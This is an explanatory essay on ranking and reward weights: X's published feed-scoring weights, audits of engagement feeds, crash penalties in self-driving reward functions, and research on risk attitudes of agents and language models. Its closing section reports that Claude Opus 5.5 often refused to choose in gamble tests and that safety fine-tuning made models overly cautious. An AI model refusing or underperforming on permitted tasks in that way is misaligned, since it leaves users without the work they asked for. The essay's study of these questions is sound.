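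## The weights in a social media ranking formula

The designers of a social media feed have to decide how much of one kind of outcome makes up for another. The liver score's designers didn't, because it measures only years of life. Twitter, which became X in July 2023, ranks posts by predicting how each user will react to them, and a like, an angry reply and a complaint to the moderators have no natural common unit. On 31 March 2023 the company published much of the code behind its main feed, along with the numbers it uses to put these reactions on one scale. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who also co-wrote the critique of the liver score, noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that no major platform had published such a formula before.

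### Ten reactions on one scale

When a user opened the feed, called For You, the software gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A neural network called the Heavy Ranker estimated the probability that the user would like, repost, reply to or report each post, among other actions. Finally, the software multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the estimates as a forecasting task and the weights as a judgement by the platform.

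Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reproduces the ten weights from the repository. The table leaves out the prefix `scored_tweets_model_weight_` from each variable name.

| Name in the repository | Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| `fav` | Like | 0.5 |
| `retweet` | Repost | 1.0 |
| `reply` | Reply | 13.5 |
| `reply_engaged_by_author` | Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75.0 |
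| `good_profile_click` | Click through to a profile, if it counts as a good one | 12.0 |
| `good_click` | Click on the post, if it counts as a good one | 11.0 |
| `good_click_v2` | Second version of the same | 10.0 |
| `video_playback50` | Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| `negative_feedback_v2` | Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74.0 |
| `report` | Report to the moderators | −369.0 |

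Written out, the score of a post for one user is

score = 0.5 × p(like) + 1 × p(repost) + 13.5 × p(reply) + … − 369 × p(report)

The formula calculates an expected utility, using the weights as utilities. The outcome is what the user does with the post, and its utility is the sum of the weights of the user's reactions. If a user likes a post and replies to it, the utility is 14, but if they read it, learn something and move on, the utility is 0. The score is the expected utility even if people who like a post are also more likely to reply to it.

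The utilities are the company's, and may not match what a reaction is worth to the person reacting. They also depend on how the company chose to describe outcomes. The list has only one entry for replies, so a furious reply and a kind one each count for 13.5.

Narayanan explains that Twitter kept the weights separate from the main code because they need frequent adjustment. The company changed the published file soon after the release.

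### How one weight reorders two posts

In an invented example, the software must choose between a neighbour's photograph of her garden and a stranger's post insulting the voters of one party. The user will probably ignore both, but the photograph is more likely to get a like and the insult is more likely to get a reply.

| | Garden photograph | Political insult |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 3% |
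| Chance of a reply | 0.5% | 2% |
| Chance of a report | 0 | 0.02% |
| Score with a reply weight of 13.5 | 0.118 | 0.211 |
| Score with a reply weight of 5 | 0.075 | 0.041 |

With the 2023 weights, the insult ranks above the photograph because its likely replies add 0.27 to its score and the small chance of a report subtracts only 0.07. Lowering the reply weight to 5, with everything else unchanged, puts the photograph first. The posts change places at a reply weight of about 7.25. The company couldn't determine whether the weight should be above or below 7.25 by predicting user behavior more accurately.

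The 2023 weights imply that a reply is worth 27 likes, and that a report cancels out 738 likes or about 27 replies. These exchange rates apply to probabilities, so a certain like adds as much to the score as a 1-in-27 chance of a reply. Utilities in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem are compared the same way. The formula uses the probability that one particular viewer will report the post, and doesn't count past likes. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains why many people were therefore wrong to conclude, when X published newer weights in 2026, that one report wipes out hundreds of likes a post has already received.

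According to JOPR, another reason given in X's code for the large weights is that rare actions need them to noticeably affect the score. This is odd in terms of expected utility, because an action's low probability already accounts for its rarity, and compensating with a larger weight raises the utility assigned to the action. The engineers may have been thinking about scaling rather than value, but the weights they chose still determine how many likes count as much as one reply in the ranking.

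Li and Gao object to adding up reactions, whatever the weights, because enough predicted likes and reposts can make up for a complete lack of replies. They class likes and reposts as quick reactions, and replies and quotations as considered ones. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 per cent of engagement on posts linking to low-credibility sources and 46.4 per cent on posts linking to high-credibility ones. They rebuilt the 2023 algorithm in a simulation calibrated on posts about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to reduce the extra exposure of low-credibility sources, and sometimes increased it. A rule that marks down any post unlikely to draw considered reactions reduced it substantially.

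The assumption that a reply shows thought is weak. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts written to provoke anger) because angry replies led people to see more of it. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes his statement. If he is right, a rule that requires replies could protect some of the posts people most want to get rid of.

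### What the engagement feed showed people

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's feed in February 2023, a few weeks before the company published its weights. They recruited 806 American users through an online crowd-working site. A browser extension recorded the first ten posts that the engagement-based feed would have shown each person, and hid them during the recording. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts in random order. Everyone judged both feeds, so differences between people can't explain the results. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

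The engagement feed showed angrier posts than the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations across all posts and 0.75 among political ones. (The standard deviation measures how much posts in the chronological feed vary. By convention, researchers call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium.) Its posts were also more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers felt angrier after seeing them, by 0.27, and thought worse of the other side, by 0.17. They also felt a little happier, by 0.12, so the feed seems to have selected for strong emotion generally. The pattern was similar when GPT-4, rather than readers, judged the posts.

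For each post, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. Compared with the chronological feed, they rated the engagement feed very slightly higher overall, by 0.06, but its political posts lower, by 0.18.

Milli and colleagues used these answers to build a third feed. They scored each of a person's twenty or so posts 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

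The method may partly explain this drawback. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side. There were also many ties, because posts could get only three possible scores, and the researchers first broke these ties at random. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility fell a good deal and people didn't see more of their own side. But that rule is a further value judgement that the participants did not make.

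The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users, and the audit covered a single period of about two weeks. The audit also can't show which weight was responsible. Bier's statement about replies, which comes from inside the company, is the best evidence of that.

### Whether clicks show what people want

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report. An engagement formula relies mostly on revealed preferences, and there is a reasonable case for this. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed than with the chronological one. Clicks are also plentiful, while few users answer surveys, and those who do may say they want serious news when they would rather watch football clips.

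A reply to a post can express disagreement as easily as interest. Stanford-led researchers asked 715 X users about their personal values, using a standard list of 19 that includes humility and hedonism, and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to get into the For You feed than posts in line with them. Users engaged more with content they disagreed with, and the algorithm responded by showing them more of it.

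The 2023 formula already included some stated preferences, such as a user pressing "not interested", which had the weight of −148 likes. Narayanan welcomed this because it lets users teach the software what they don't want. He was also glad that the formula seemed to ignore passive behaviour such as pausing over a post. However, Milli and colleagues list staying on a post for at least two minutes among the ten predicted reactions. The weights of August 2026 explicitly include passive attention, at 0.004 per second, so on the coefficients alone 125 seconds of looking equals one like.

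Even with better knowledge of what users want, the formula would still leave out everyone else. Only one item in the 2023 list, a reply that the post's author engages with, depends on anyone other than the viewer. If a post attacks someone, the harm to that person lowers the score only to the extent that the viewer is likely to object. The audit suggests that viewers often don't object when the target belongs to an opposing group.

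A feed that shifts its users' policy priorities may also affect people who never open the app, because they live under the resulting policies. In a 2023 experiment, researchers randomly gave 4,965 active American X users the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (Nature Asia, 2026). Those who got the algorithmic feed used X more, moved towards conservative policy priorities and more often followed conservative activists. Moving people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one barely changed their views, so leaving the feed doesn't necessarily undo its effects. The evidence on political effects is mixed, however. Milli and colleagues cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on hostility between parties. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the weights.

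One argument for letting the company set the weights is that it owns the service and users can leave or switch to the chronological feed. This is a reasonable answer to a user who dislikes the feed, but it doesn't help someone whom a post insults in front of strangers. Letting each user choose the weights doesn't help that person either. Legislators could set limits to protect third parties, although many people would rightly be nervous about a government deciding how much an angry political reply should count.

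The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to disclose their main ranking parameters in plain language and offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). Platforms must also assess and reduce risks to such things as elections and public health, which gives third parties some protection. The EU has so far not set the weights itself.

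Users may lose little from that protection. Northwestern University (2026) describes a test of three feeds, one ranked by engagement, one by date, and one that moved down toxic posts and posts from people who post constantly. Over two months and roughly 20 million posts, the third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. However, the researchers chose that objective, and someone would have to defend their definition of toxic to the people whose posts were moved down.

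### Ranking by date also has weights

Defenders of engagement ranking can reply that no feed is neutral, including a chronological one. A chronological feed gives all the weight to a post's age and none to reactions, so a post that half its readers would report ranks as high as any other of the same age. An account that posts thirty times a day gets thirty times the space of one that posts once. As Milli and colleagues point out, people also tend to follow accounts that the engagement feed has shown them, so the engagement algorithm affects what appears in the chronological feed.

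The reply is correct, so supporters of ranking by date also have to defend their choice, but this doesn't make all rankings equally good. Users can predict what ranking by date will do and can change the result by unfollowing someone, whereas few would guess that a reply counts as much as 27 likes. With ranking by date, the company also doesn't have to decide how much anger to accept for the sake of conversation. However, ranking by date can't favour a good post over a bad one.

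### What X has published since 2023

For more than three years, X's later releases showed how the system worked but not the numbers it used. Bekavac and Mayer traced each decision in the 2025 release from the finished feed back through the code. They found 13 points where the working system depends on something the release leaves out, including models and configuration values. In January 2026 X published a rebuilt system whose ranking model derives from Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reports that Musk promised updates every four weeks and conceded that the algorithm was "dumb". A version released in May still lacked the weights. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July Musk promised to publish X's entire code after a security review, and to let outsiders check that it matched the running system.

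The working weights followed on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) reproduces the full list. The table compares the main entries with those from 2023.

| | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of a reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Weight of a report | −369 | −234 |
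| Likes that equal one reply | 27 | 10 |
| Likes that one report cancels | 738 | 468 |
| Replies that one report cancels | 27 | 47 |

A report now carries less weight relative to a like and more relative to a reply. In the invented example, the new weights put the garden photograph ahead, 0.075 to 0.068. Copying a post's link has the largest positive weight, 20, equal to 40 likes. Muting an author has a weight of −58.8 and blocking one only −31.2, although most people would consider blocking the stronger step.

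X responded to the complaint about angry replies by giving more weight to replies between friends. If two users follow each other, the reply weight for their original posts is 20 instead of 5. Bier described this as a 15-fold boost, but JOPR reads the code as adding 15 to the base weight, which makes the boost fourfold. On that reading, X decided that a conversation with a friend is worth four times as much as one with a stranger. Bier also said that the change cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but his statement is the only source for that figure.

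The formula then applies further multipliers to the sum. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75 per cent of their score, and a second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent. In 2023, the formula also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. These multipliers affect how much attention each author gets, which matters to authors even when readers don't care which of two similar posts they see.

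The weights that X says it currently uses are public, but the company updates them, so anyone relying on them should check the repository. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that outside researchers trained and ran the scoring system before the release. This shows that the published code works, but it doesn't prove that X's servers run the same code with the same weights. Bekavac and Mayer stress that outsiders generally can't confirm this. X also withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. The company says spammers could use the details to evade those systems.

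### Letting users set the objective

The Stanford-led researchers who compared feeds with values have built a browser extension that lets users change the objective. It reorders a person's feed by the values they report holding, so someone who cares about humility and little about power would see posts ranked accordingly. The ranking uses what users say they value instead of what the company guesses from their behaviour, and X doesn't need to change its weights.

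Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, says that the extension won't solve everything and could produce feeds that only reflect a person's own tastes. The 2023 audit found a similar problem when it ranked posts by stated preference. Michael Bernstein, a co-author of the study, wants feeds to balance confrontation and agreement. The group suggests favouring posts that appeal to values people on different sides share. Someone would still have to decide how much weight to give bridging divides when a user has asked for something else.

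Since August 2026, anyone has also been able to propose changes to X's ranking code on GitHub, where X publishes it, and X's engineers review the proposals.

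## Self-driving cars, personal agents and attitudes to risk

Like X's engineers, designers who train a self-driving car by reinforcement learning have to put unlike outcomes, including collisions, on one scale. The reward function typically adds points for progress or speed and subtracts points for a crash. The size of that penalty determines how many crashes count as acceptable in return for getting people to their destinations.

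### The price of a crash

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, calculated this trade-off for published research. They reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examined ten closely, writing to the researchers for details the papers left out. They had enough information to do the calculation for nine of the ten.

For each of the nine, they estimated the total reward of three trips. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the third it stays parked. Nearly everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash. In seven of the nine reward functions, the crash scored higher than staying parked. One of the seven came with CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the other papers use. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and takes off 0.00002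 for total damage to the car, so wrecking the car costs as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. A car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route earns about 501 points, and a parked car earns none. (Another of the seven was for a racing video game, where this hardly matters.)

The remaining two reward functions ranked the trips correctly, so the question becomes how much risk of a crash they tolerate. Knox and colleagues answered it with the kind of gamble that defines utility in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. One of the two papers trained a car to cross an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. A successful crossing takes about four seconds and scores 0.8. A car that waits until the 20-second time limit scores −1, and one that crashes halfway scores −10.1. If p is the chance of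 success, driving and waiting have the same expected return when

p × 0.8 + (1 − p) × (−10.1) = −1

which gives a p of about 0.835, or roughly five successful crossings for every crash. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, the car breaks even at one collision every 0.11 kilometres. The other paper's reward function breaks even at one collision every 1.02 kilometres.

Knox and colleagues compared these rates with police-reported collisions in the United States. Drivers aged 16 and 17 crash most often per kilometre, and the researchers multiplied that group's rate by 37 to get a rough figure for drunk teenagers. Even under the more cautious of the two reward functions, a car breaks even when it crashes about 2,000 times as often as drunk teenagers do. The intersection car would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10 to break even at the drunk teenagers' rate.

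The time limit also affects the crash rate at which the car breaks even. The researchers who trained the intersection car allowed 60 seconds for crossings where something blocks the view. Waiting then loses the car 3 points instead of 1, and if a successful crossing still takes four seconds, the break-even rate is one collision every 0.05 kilometres. Whoever lengthened the time limit probably wasn't thinking about how dangerous a car should be, but the change more than doubled the highest crash rate at which driving is worthwhile.

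These comparisons are rough. A bump counted as a collision in a simulator might never be reported to the police on a real road, and Knox and colleagues had to guess some speeds and route lengths. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. But the gap is so large that even a tenfold error would make little difference. The figures come from research systems, so we can't infer from them how the companies that run driverless cars weigh a crash.

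All eight research groups that described their design process had adjusted the reward function by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. One defence of the low penalties they arrived at is that a car that has barely begun to learn crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can begin with a car that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. This seems right, because a collision is equally bad at every stage of training, even if a beginner needs a lower penalty to start moving.

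Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that designers no longer have to invent weights. Governments already do this for deaths. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure used to weigh the cost of a safety measure against small reductions in the risk of death. Using such a figure would at least give the penalty a public justification, though people could still contest it, since the rich will pay more than the poor to avoid the same risk.

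### Pure risk aversion and two readings of utility

Designers who agreed on the value of every outcome would still have to decide how a machine should treat uncertainty about which outcome will occur. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two fatal accidents. The team would certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it would have a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and would otherwise save nobody.

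Going to the second accident would save more lives on average, 1.5 rather than one. Thoma expects that many people would send the team to the first even if they had time to think, and she finds this neither irrational nor immoral. If the chance of success at the second accident were only 34 per cent, the average there would still be slightly higher, at 1.02 lives, but it is hard to see what would be wrong with saving the one person.

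Diminishing marginal utility can't explain this choice if the third life matters as much as the first. The remaining explanation is pure risk aversion, which means accepting less expected value to reduce uncertainty, even when every unit of the good is worth the same.

Whether a machine that maximises expected utility can be risk-averse in this way depends on what utility is. On the reading Thoma calls substantive, utility measures how good an outcome is, or how far it satisfies a goal. If all lives count equally, saving nobody, one person and three people have utilities of 0, 1 and 3, and the machine has to take the gamble. On the formal reading, which is popular among economists, utilities are just numbers that represent an agent's preferences. A dispatcher who saves the one person might have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.8, which give the gamble an expected utility of 0.9. The 1.8 only represents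 what the dispatcher would choose, so it doesn't imply that the second and third victims matter less.

AI designers generally follow the substantive reading. They write an objective function that scores how well each outcome meets the goals, and train the machine to maximise its expected score. The machine is therefore neutral to risk in whatever the function measures, even if nobody decided that it should be. The designer of the rescue centre could enter 1.8 for saving three people. But if the same function also weighed lives against costs, the centre would spend less on saving the second and third person than on the first, even when no risk was involved.

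Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory avoids this by keeping value and risk separate. For a gamble with two outcomes, it starts with the value of the worse one and adds the possible improvement multiplied by r(p), a function of the probability p of getting that improvement. If r(p) = p, the agent is neutral towards risk. If r(p) = p², a 50 per cent chance counts as 25 per cent, and the gamble on three lives is worth 0.75 lives, less than saving one life for certain. The drawback is that somebody has to choose r as well as the utility function.

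Some common attitudes to risk don't fit expected utility on either reading. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953.

| Bet | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| C | 11% | 0 | 89% |
| D | 0 | 10% | 90% |

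Most people choose A over B, and D over C. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, choosing A over B means that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million). Choosing D over C means the opposite. No utility function over amounts of money is consistent with both choices, so a machine that made the same choices as most people couldn't be maximising the expected value of such a function.

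### Whose decision the machine is making

Thoma's moral proxy problem is the question of whom a machine acts for when it makes such a choice. It could act for the person who would otherwise have decided, such as the driver or the human dispatcher, or for someone who controls many machines at once, such as a designer or a regulator.

A human dispatcher might face the choice between the two accidents once in a career. The designer of an automated centre sets a rule for every such case. If the cases are independent, the comparison changes quickly as they accumulate:

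| Number of dispatches | Lives saved by always taking the certain option | Average saved by always gambling | Chance that gambling saves fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 17% |
| 20 | 20 | 30 | 6% |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | 0.04% |

Over 100 dispatches, the gambling rule does better if the gamble succeeds at least 34 times, which is almost certain when each gamble has a 50% chance of success. Thoma concludes that a designer who still chose the certain option would be unreasonably risk-averse.

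Her driving example works the same way. A self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two people in a car behind. Thoma expects many drivers to stay in the lane to rule out killing two people, though this seems less obvious than in the rescue case. Over 100,000 such situations, cars that stay in their lane kill 300 people on average and cars that change lanes kill 200.

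The economist Paul Samuelson argued that one person's refusal to take a gamble once but willingness to take it a hundred times is hard to reconcile with expected utility. Thoma points out that nobody is inconsistent in her cases, because the dispatcher and the designer are different people facing different decisions, but the machine can follow only one rule.

### Shared faults and individual claims

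Thoma assumes that the outcomes are independent, which is often false for machines that run the same software or work in the same storm. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a shared fault makes all 100 gambles fail, so that nobody is saved, and that otherwise each gamble succeeds with a probability of five ninths. Each gamble still has a 50 per cent chance of success overall, and the teams still save 150 lives on average. But the chance of saving fewer than 100 lives rises from 0.04 per cent to about 10 per cent.

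If all the gambles succeed or fail together, the designer has an even chance of saving 300 people or none. This is the single dispatcher's choice on a larger scale, with as much reason to avoid the risk. People who maximise expected lives saved will still gamble, because correlation doesn't change the average. But Thoma's argument was meant to persuade people who don't accept that principle, and it relied on gambling being almost certain to save more people.

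A mistaken probability is worse, because the loss becomes more certain as the number of cases grows. If the software estimates a 50 per cent chance of success and the true figure is 30 per cent, gambling saves 90 people per hundred dispatches on average, ten fewer than the certain option. Gambling breaks even when the chance of success is one third. A designer who demands a safety margin for this reason isn't showing pure risk aversion, and can use records of past rescues to decide how large the margin should be.

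Thoma also sets aside the question of who bears the risk. When harm to one of two people is unavoidable, an expected utility calculation that treats the two harms as equally bad rates choosing a victim and tossing a coin equally, although tossing a coin seems fairer. In the rescue case, the lone victim loses a certain rescue if the team goes to the other three, who each lose a 50 per cent chance of rescue if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the strongest individual claim should take priority would save the lone victim in all hundred cases, because what happens at other accidents doesn't weaken that person's claim.

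A defender of gambling can reply that people don't know in advance which victim they will be. If everyone is equally likely to be any of the four, the gambling rule gives each person a 37.5 per cent chance of survival and the certain option gives 25 per cent, so everyone has a reason to prefer the gamble. This is a good reply as long as the chances are equal. But if the single victims are mostly farm workers and the groups of three are mostly motorists, the gambling rule means abandoning the farm workers every time, and the figure of 150 lives doesn't show this.

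In the driving example, concern for individuals favours changing lanes, as the average does. Staying in the lane imposes a 0.3 per cent risk on the person at the roadside, while changing lanes imposes a 0.1 per cent risk on each person in the other car.

### User settings and common principles

If people can reasonably differ about risk, a company or government may not want to impose one attitude on everyone. Thoma discusses two ways to avoid this. Manufacturers could let users choose their own machine's risk settings. Or they could look for principles that people with different reasonable views can all accept, and build those into every machine.

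Letting people choose their own settings can create a collective action problem, in which each person's choice benefits them individually but everyone ends up worse off. Thoma takes the car example from the philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller. Suppose a selfish setting lowers the owner's risk of death by one unit and raises the risk to other road users by two units in total. Every owner gains by choosing it, but if they all do, each person's risk rises by one unit on average. They would all be better off accepting a compulsory setting that rules out the selfish one.

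Thoma's own cases are different, because one car's choice doesn't change the outcomes or probabilities that another car faces. A risk-averse owner would get nothing in return for accepting a risk-neutral rule, so wouldn't agree to it. Thoma therefore sees respect for disagreement as a promising argument for letting individuals decide in such cases.

That argument gives too little weight to people who don't own the car. In the lane example, the passenger is safe either way, and neither the person at the roadside nor the people in the other car can change the setting. Thoma herself observes that a compulsory setting is paternalistic only if the decision was the user's to make. It plausibly is when the user's own savings are at stake, but much less so when a stranger's life is. Similarly, a social media user's choice of feed doesn't settle how much abuse other people should have to put up with.

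Some machines would have no settings, and their designers wouldn't know what each user wants. Thoma mentions Buchak's principle that when we choose for others without knowing what they want, we should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. A commenter on a shorter essay by Thoma objected that if a person could reasonably send the team to either accident, modelling the machine on a person doesn't determine where it should send the team. Buchak's principle would determine this, although it again means choosing the option that almost certainly saves fewer people over many cases.

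The moral proxy problem also affects who should take the blame. It seems unfair to hold a manufacturer responsible for the total number of deaths if that number rises because its cars copy cautious owners. But if the cars follow a risk-neutral rule instead, an owner could unfairly be blamed for a decision they would have rejected. Many writers on AI ethics say that designers and users share responsibility, which Thoma thinks is harder to maintain when designers and users would justify different choices. She doesn't think the right solution is obvious and suspects that it depends on the context.

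### Whether a personal agent should copy its user

A personal agent that books restaurants or manages savings mostly takes risks with its own user's interests, so the case for copying the user's attitude to risk is stronger. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50 per cent chance of getting into the new one, which doesn't take reservations. Nate goes to the new restaurant anyway, while Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant that used only their valuations and the probabilities would make the same choice for both, which would be the wrong choice for one of them.

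Most people in experiments behave more like Kate. In a study by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, participants chose between a safer and a riskier lottery in each of ten pairs. Depending on the conditions, 56 to 81 per cent were risk-averse, 13 to 29 per cent were risk-neutral and 6 to 15 per cent sought risk. Hans Binswanger offered farmers in India real lotteries with prizes that sometimes exceeded a month's income. Nearly all were somewhat risk-averse, and more so when the stakes were higher.

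Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxy agents, which represent their users and copy their attitudes to risk, from off-the-shelf tools. A tool is supposed to bring about good results, and its developer sets or limits the attitude to risk that achieves them. An assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in someone's name is closer to a proxy. A driving system is closer to a tool, since it shouldn't copy the risk attitude of an owner who likes to cut across lanes of traffic at high speed.

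The choice also depends on why people avoid risk. Avoiding risk may only be a strategy for getting what they want, in which case an agent with a better strategy serves them better. Or they may care about the risk itself. Clatterbuck and colleagues ask readers to imagine that a financial adviser secretly stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a wild bet and wins, leaving the client slightly richer. If the client has still lost something of value, risk matters for its own sake. Most clients would surely be furious, but their anger doesn't prove that they lost anything by being exposed to the risk, because they might be angry only that the adviser didn't ask.

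Even if an agent is meant to defer to its user, it may be unclear which of the user's attitudes it should follow. Someone who picks the safe option for every investment will very probably retire with much less money, and may be just as anxious about that. This is the same conflict as the one between the dispatcher and the designer, but within one person. Financial advisers often deal with it by offering ready-made packages instead of letting clients decide on each investment.

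Copying a user's attitude to risk also requires measuring it. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider asking users directly, observing their behaviour and presenting them with hypothetical gambles. They find some methods much more reliable than others. Hypothetical gambles are unreliable because people's answers don't predict what they do when the choice is real, and different methods give inconsistent results. As a starting point, they propose sorting users into general risk classes, without training a model on each user's choices. They also advise against assuming that any one formal theory of risk correctly describes the user.

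A few fixed classes seem sensible because the measurements are too poor to support a precise personal setting. But the developer still has to decide where to divide the classes, and whether to offer one for people who want to bet everything.

An agent's circumstances can also make it behave as if it had a different attitude to risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to stop when their resources run out. Such agents can become risk-averse or risk-seeking in ways that the person they act for doesn't want. Imagine a trading agent with £10 that earns a safe £1 a day for 100 days, but has to stop if its account reaches zero. Someone offers it a coin toss that wins £12 or loses £10. A firm that can open another account should want the agent to accept, since the toss gains £1 on average. But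 the agent should refuse, because it would lose all its future earnings if it lost the toss.

### How language models respond to gambles

Many personal agents now run on language models, which tend to seek or avoid risk in ways that usually nobody chose. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gave models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a certain amount from 5 to 15 tokens. The amount at which a model switches from the gamble to the certain option is its certainty equivalent, the amount it treats as equal in value to the gamble. A risk-neutral agent should switch at about 10 tokens.

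OpenAI's full-size models became more risk-neutral with each generation. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues treat the last figure as perfect neutrality, presumably because the offers rose in whole tokens and a switch between 9 and 10 is recorded as about 9.5. They attribute the trend to newer models calculating expected values and choosing the option with the higher one. Many of these models did the same when the stakes were not monetary or the scenario involved legal constraints.

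Anthropic's models were the exception. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse and paid more attention to context, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose at all. Opus 5 was also the least stable of the four leading models in one test. Over repeated runs its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, against less than 0.04 for the others, and it moved by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether the model saw the certain amounts together or one at a time. (The text of the study calls Opus 5 more stable, but a larger standard deviation means the opposite.)

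A model can be risk-neutral about the amounts in a gamble and still serve its user badly. An agent that was risk-neutral about pounds would stake a user's entire £50,000 savings on a coin toss that paid £101,000 or nothing, because the average payout is £50,500. Hardly anyone would want this, since losing everything hurts far more than doubling one's savings helps. The gambles were also all at even odds, so they provide little evidence of how models treat a one-in-a-million disaster.

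The study uses hypothetical gambles. Clatterbuck, one of its co-authors, found in an earlier report that such gambles predict people's real decisions poorly. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they may also predict poorly what models do when acting on their own.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) used more realistic tasks in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. Six models and 100 people steered a drone past obstacles, assigned patients to levels of urgency and invested money. In each task they judged how dangerous the situation was before deciding what to do, which let the researchers distinguish models that misjudge danger from models that accept it. Five of the six models kept nearly the same rank for risk-taking across the tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks.

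Sun and colleagues conclude that most models have a stable attitude to risk, but they tested only six models, so the evidence is weak. They got perfect agreement between the rankings only after leaving out Grok 4. With all six models, the correlation between the drone task and each of the others was 0.33, which could easily be due to chance. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support, as it also reports stable profiles, from conservative to aggressive, when models play against copies of themselves or against other models. Sun and colleagues found that attitudes to risk varied less among the models than among the people. If millions of users rely on a handful of models, the range of attitudes behind their decisions could narrow.

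Part of a model's caution may come from training it to behave well. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, tested 50 models with five measures of risk attitude, repeating each measure 100 times per model. In one task, a model could invest any part of 10 dollars, with a 67 per cent chance of losing the stake and a 33 per cent chance of winning two and a half times that amount. The investment gains about 15 cents per dollar on average, so a risk-neutral model should invest all 10 dollars. Some models did, and others invested nothing.

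Ouyang and colleagues then fine-tuned five models on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour. A 10 per cent increase in a model's ethics score lowered its appetite for risk by 2 to 8 per cent. When they asked models to forecast companies' investment from transcripts of earnings calls, moderate training sometimes improved the forecasts, but heavy training made them too low. The five included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, so the percentages may not apply to the models that Mikaelson and colleagues found to be almost risk-neutral. But the refusals by Opus 5.5 suggest that excessive caution hasn't disappeared.

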